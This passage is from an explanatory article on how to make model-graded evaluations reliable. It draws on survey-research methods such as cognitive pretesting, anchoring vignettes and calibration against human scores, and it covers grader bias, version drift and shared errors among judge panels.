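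A low figure here isn't necessarily good, because the models gave their first verdict with false labels in view, and a model that had followed those labels should change its verdict. A test with padding is easier to interpret. When Tapwal and colleagues added redundant text to one summary, verdicts shifted towards it by 4–11 points with the simple prompt, 9–14 points with the list of criteria, and 0–2 points with Proof-Before-Preference. Graders using that protocol also called 82–94% of the equal pairs a tie when there were no labels. Those verdicts were correct, but a grader that called nearly everything a tie would resist padding just as well. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and its main results don't compare the verdicts with human ones.

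*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) did make that comparison, using 1,500 pairs of answers for which people had already recorded a preference. In the two locked protocols, the final call contained only the notes, without the question or the answers.

| Protocol | Agreement with people, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agreement with people, GPT-5 | Average output tokens, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
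| Ordinary comparison | 75.3% | 75.8% | 1,279 |
| Evidence and verdict in one call | 76.0% | 75.6% | 1,864 |
| Notes on both answers, then a verdict from the notes | 71.7% | 70.0% | 4,183 |
| Separate notes on each answer, then a verdict from the notes | 67.3% | 69.2% | 6,825 |

Deciding from notes on both answers also made the order of the answers matter more. Swapping the answers changed 18.9% of Claude's verdicts, up from 10.9% with an ordinary comparison, and 15.9% of GPT-5's, up from 8.3%. Notes leave things out, and a grader that sees only the notes can't detect the omissions. Singh points out that the locked protocols also added a call and froze the notes, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

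Asking for evidence did no harm by itself, so an evaluator can keep the notes to inspect later. The safer design locks the blind grade and keeps the original answer in the prompt at every stage, as in the protocol above, though neither study tested that full sequence.

### Pretesting the rubric

Survey researchers test new questions on a few people before using them. In a *cognitive interview*, they ask a respondent to think aloud or restate the question. An evaluator can similarly ask the grader to restate a criterion, such as "gives good security advice", and list what would make an answer fail. If the list includes "doesn't explain why each setting matters" and the evaluator never intended that, the criterion needs rewording. This check should be done in a separate conversation from the grading, because the restatement would otherwise become context for the grades.

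This method assumes that respondents can report how they understand a question. People do so imperfectly, and the evidence suggests that models do so less reliably. The graders that favoured stories with newer dates almost never mentioned the dates when explaining their choices. Tapwal and colleagues found that changing labels led models to rewrite their explanations even when the verdict stayed the same.

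Stated confidence has similar limits. Reiter and colleagues found that a model's confidence was a better guide to whether it would give the same label under another task design than to whether human annotators would agree with it. The average gap between confidence and actual agreement was 5–6 percentage points for the model's own labels and 11–16 points for the human majority label.

The evaluator should therefore test the restatement, in this case by grading two versions of an answer, one that explains the settings and one that only lists them. If both pass, the grader isn't applying the rule it stated. This takes a few dozen calls. Pretesting on people can also find unclear wording, but Reiter and colleagues warn that it can't show how a particular model will respond to a particular design.

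### Anchoring vignettes

People use rating scales differently, so "good" health may mean different things in different countries. Some surveys ask respondents to rate short descriptions of several fictional people as well as themselves. These descriptions, called *anchoring vignettes*, are the same for everyone, so differences in how respondents rate them reveal differences in how people use the scale.

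For graders, the vignettes can be fixed answers of varying quality. In this example, two graders give the same score to a new answer:

| | Weak vignette | Middling vignette | Strong vignette | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader P | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Grader Q | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Grader P considers the new answer middling, while grader Q considers it as good as the strong vignette. The raw scores hide this disagreement.

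The method assumes that a grader uses the scale in the same way for vignettes and real answers, and that every grader perceives the same quality in a vignette. The first assumption is plausible if the grader scores both with the same prompt, in separate calls, and if the vignettes resemble the real answers. The second fails if a grader favours its own model family and a model from that family wrote the vignettes, so people or unrelated models should write them.

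The scored examples that Lail and Markham put in the prompt are similar to vignettes, but they chose a different random example for each question. Vignettes stay the same throughout and don't need to be in the prompt when the grader scores other answers. They require only a few extra gradings per grader. Without human scores, though, they can only align graders with one another, and all the graders may still be too harsh.

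### Calibration on human-scored answers

Psychologists have long corrected for *response styles*, such as a habit of choosing the middle or the ends of a scale. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) connects that work to adjusting model scores. The simplest adjustment is to have people and the grader score the same sample of answers, then subtract the average gap between the grader's scores and people's from the grader's scores.

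Sunkavalli tested this on Portuguese essays with a 1,000-point scale. Without calibration, the models' root-mean-square error was 191 points. Correcting the average gap reduced it to 167 with 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Fitting a straight line to 100 essays gave 154, which was not clearly better. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores gave 178 because it fitted the quirks of the sample.

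A simple formula shows why the gains level off so soon. Let *d* be the typical disagreement that remains after a perfect correction of the average gap. With *n* human-scored essays, the estimate of the gap has an error of about *d*/√*n*, so the typical error of a corrected score is

√(*d*² + *d*²/*n*) = *d* × √(1 + 1/*n*).

With *d* at 159 points, this gives 167, 162 and 160 for the three sample sizes, the same as Sunkavalli's results. More human scores can't bring the error below 159 points. Some of that error may be due to the human scores themselves, which came from practice-essay websites that gave no information about the markers.

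Ten essays are too few if the evaluator wants to report an average. Over 400 answers, individual disagreements largely cancel out, but an error in the estimated gap between human and model scores shifts every score equally. That error is about 50 points with 10 essays, 29 with 30 and 16 with 100. An evaluation with a pass mark therefore needs more human scores than one that only compares two systems, because the error cancels out in the comparison.

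Evidence on reusing a correction is mixed. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* reports that corrections learned on another task performed only slightly worse than task-specific ones. In Sunkavalli's study, however, a model's severity changed by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores between the Portuguese and English essays. Severity may also differ by criterion within one task, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fits a separate line for each criterion.

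Calibration is a poor way to fix a confound. If only one system's answers include old scores, applying a single correction to the whole evaluation leaves the unfair difference in place. Deleting the old scores is much easier than correcting each system separately, which would require a human-scored sample for each.

### Monitoring for version changes

When a survey organisation changes its questionnaire, it may run the old and new versions together for a while to measure the break in the trend. Sunkavalli's 20-essay check applies the same idea to graders. It reliably caught four of the five version changes and gave false alarms in 4–6% of checks where the version hadn't changed.

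Tracking the grader's agreement with human scores was less efficient. This method detected the 133-point drop between two versions of Claude Sonnet 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% of the time with 50. It also couldn't show whether the new version was stricter or more lenient.

If *s* is the standard deviation of the change in individual scores and *Δ* is the smallest change in the average that matters, the number of answers needed for an 80% chance of detection is roughly

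*n* = (2.8 × *s* / *Δ*)².

With *s* at 0.6 marks and *Δ* at 0.2, that is about 71 answers.

Sunkavalli also sent 12 fixed essays to every model at the start, in the middle and at the end of data collection. One model stopped accepting requests partway through. Evaluators should therefore score the test set with the current version at the start, because that version may no longer be available when a new one arrives. If both versions have scored the same 100 human-scored essays, the evaluator can correct each version's scores separately. In Sunkavalli's data, this correction reduced the false 133-point drop to almost zero on average, and to within 13 points of zero in 95% of simulated cases.

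The model calls are cheap. Sunkavalli's study used 110,571 calls and cost about $460, so 100 gradings would cost around 42 cents at the same prices. Most of the expense is in getting human scores and replacing some test answers as the systems under evaluation change.

### Practices that transfer poorly

Questionnaire designers sometimes put filler questions between two related ones, hoping that the earlier one will fade from people's minds. Filler doesn't remove the earlier text from a grading prompt, so the model can still draw on it at any point. The filler may also influence the model's grades. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier material entirely and uses fewer tokens than a page of filler.

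Averaging repeated calls makes scores steadier but doesn't remove the error that the grader's calls share. In Sunkavalli's study, the average of three calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error of 243 points and was 189 points too low overall. Repeated calls had a standard deviation of about 43 points across the models, so averaging an unlimited number of calls would reduce the typical error only to about 242. Perfectly correcting the 189-point bias would reduce it to √(243² − 189²) = 153.

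Averaging is more useful for picking the best of several answers, as in Lail and Markham's experiment, because an error shared by all the scores doesn't affect the choice.

A model can also repeat its answers perfectly and still judge poorly. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, had Gemini 3 Flash predict which of two web page designs had won a live test with real visitors. On 31 tests where repeated votes had been unanimous, a separate run gave the same prediction every time. Yet the unanimous predictions were right on only 75.8% of 33 tests, while always choosing the new design would have been right on 93.9%. The sample is too small to prove that the model has no skill, but its perfect agreement wasn't evidence that it had any.

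Panels of different models have a similar weakness because the models share some of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models labelled the logical relation between sentences. On the main dataset, they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent voters, and the first five models accounted for 2.0 of those. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The majority vote beat the best single model by 0.2 points on one dataset and lost by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

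Comparing the panel with its best model is a demanding test, though, because the researchers needed human labels to identify that model. On the main dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for its average member. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) also found that averaging three different models gave scores 35–37% closer to human ratings of sentiment and toxicity. A small panel is therefore a sensible precaution when an evaluator has no human scores for choosing a grader, but a report is misleading if it counts nine matching verdicts as nine independent pieces of evidence.

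Human panels can share errors too. Dooskin estimates that 15 experts who predicted the winning web pages provided about 1.8 independent votes.

### Frameworks from survey research

Several groups have turned survey methods into general frameworks for AI labelling. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) published one in 2026. AAPOR's *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* recommends four checks:

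- **Validity:** does the tool carry out the intended task and not merely a similar one?
- **Performance:** how well does it do that task?
- **Sensitivity:** do the results change under slightly different prompts, data or models?
- **Reliability:** do the results stay the same when the conditions do?

Tests of context effects mostly measure sensitivity, and repeated calls measure only reliability. The framework sets no pass marks because acceptable performance depends on the intended use.

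Reiter and colleagues built their tweet experiment around these checks. Among designs that didn't ask for confidence, changing the task design moved the models' estimates 1.4 times as much as people's for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. These ratios are approximate because the human and model designs weren't identical. The researchers recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs for every candidate model.

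Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, took three checks that surveys use to detect careless respondents and applied them to Llama 3.1 models that sorted 816 biomedical papers by type of contribution. The first check changes which letter (A, B or C) each option has. The second keeps each option's letter but changes the order of the list, which helps separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. The third changes the question to what the paper's main contribution is *not*. These checks changed between 5% and 25% of the labels, and larger models were more stable. In the rare categories, about half of the labels that matched the experts' were unreliable, which would not be visible from an accuracy score alone.

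Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical framework for human labels. In its simplest form, a label equals the true value plus three errors:

label = truth + item difficulty + annotator tendency + situation.

For a model grader, the annotator's tendency corresponds to severity, and the situation includes everything else in the prompt.

These frameworks borrow explanations from survey research that may not fit models. Li compares unstable models with survey respondents who save effort by giving the first acceptable answer, but a model's label can change for other reasons. For example, negated questions are harder to process, so a contradictory answer may result from trouble with the word "not" and reveal little about the original label. The checks are still useful as tests of stability, whatever the cause.

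Another problem is the treatment of situational error. Chew and colleagues describe it in people as the result of passing conditions, such as tiredness or distraction, that vary between sessions. But a grading pipeline may show the same misleading line beside every answer. Grading more answers won't average out the resulting error, so the evaluator has to treat it as a bias.

A broader objection is that stable results can still be inaccurate, as the web page predictions showed. Reiter and colleagues also accept that sensitivity to design may matter less for comparisons, if every group gets the same design and it affects them all equally. An evaluator can test whether the effect is equal by checking whether the gap between two systems changes when the design changes.

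### What an evaluation report should disclose

Reiter and colleagues ask researchers to report the model and its version, the prompt, the task structure, how many items share a prompt, any request for confidence, the temperature and the dates. For a model-graded evaluation, a fuller list would be:

- one complete grading prompt per system, with every difference between them other than the answer
- the grader's exact version and settings, and the dates of grading
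- the number of answers and criteria per call, how the evaluator ordered them, and whether any conversation history carried over
- the source of the reference answers, and how the grader treats valid answers that they omit
- the measured effect of each piece of context that the evaluator tested, with its interval, noise baseline and tolerance
- the number of human-scored answers, what the human scorers saw, and the results before and after calibration
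- any change of grader, rubric or common opponent during the project, with scores on a fixed set of answers before and after
- the number of repeated calls and graders behind each score, and how strongly their errors correlate
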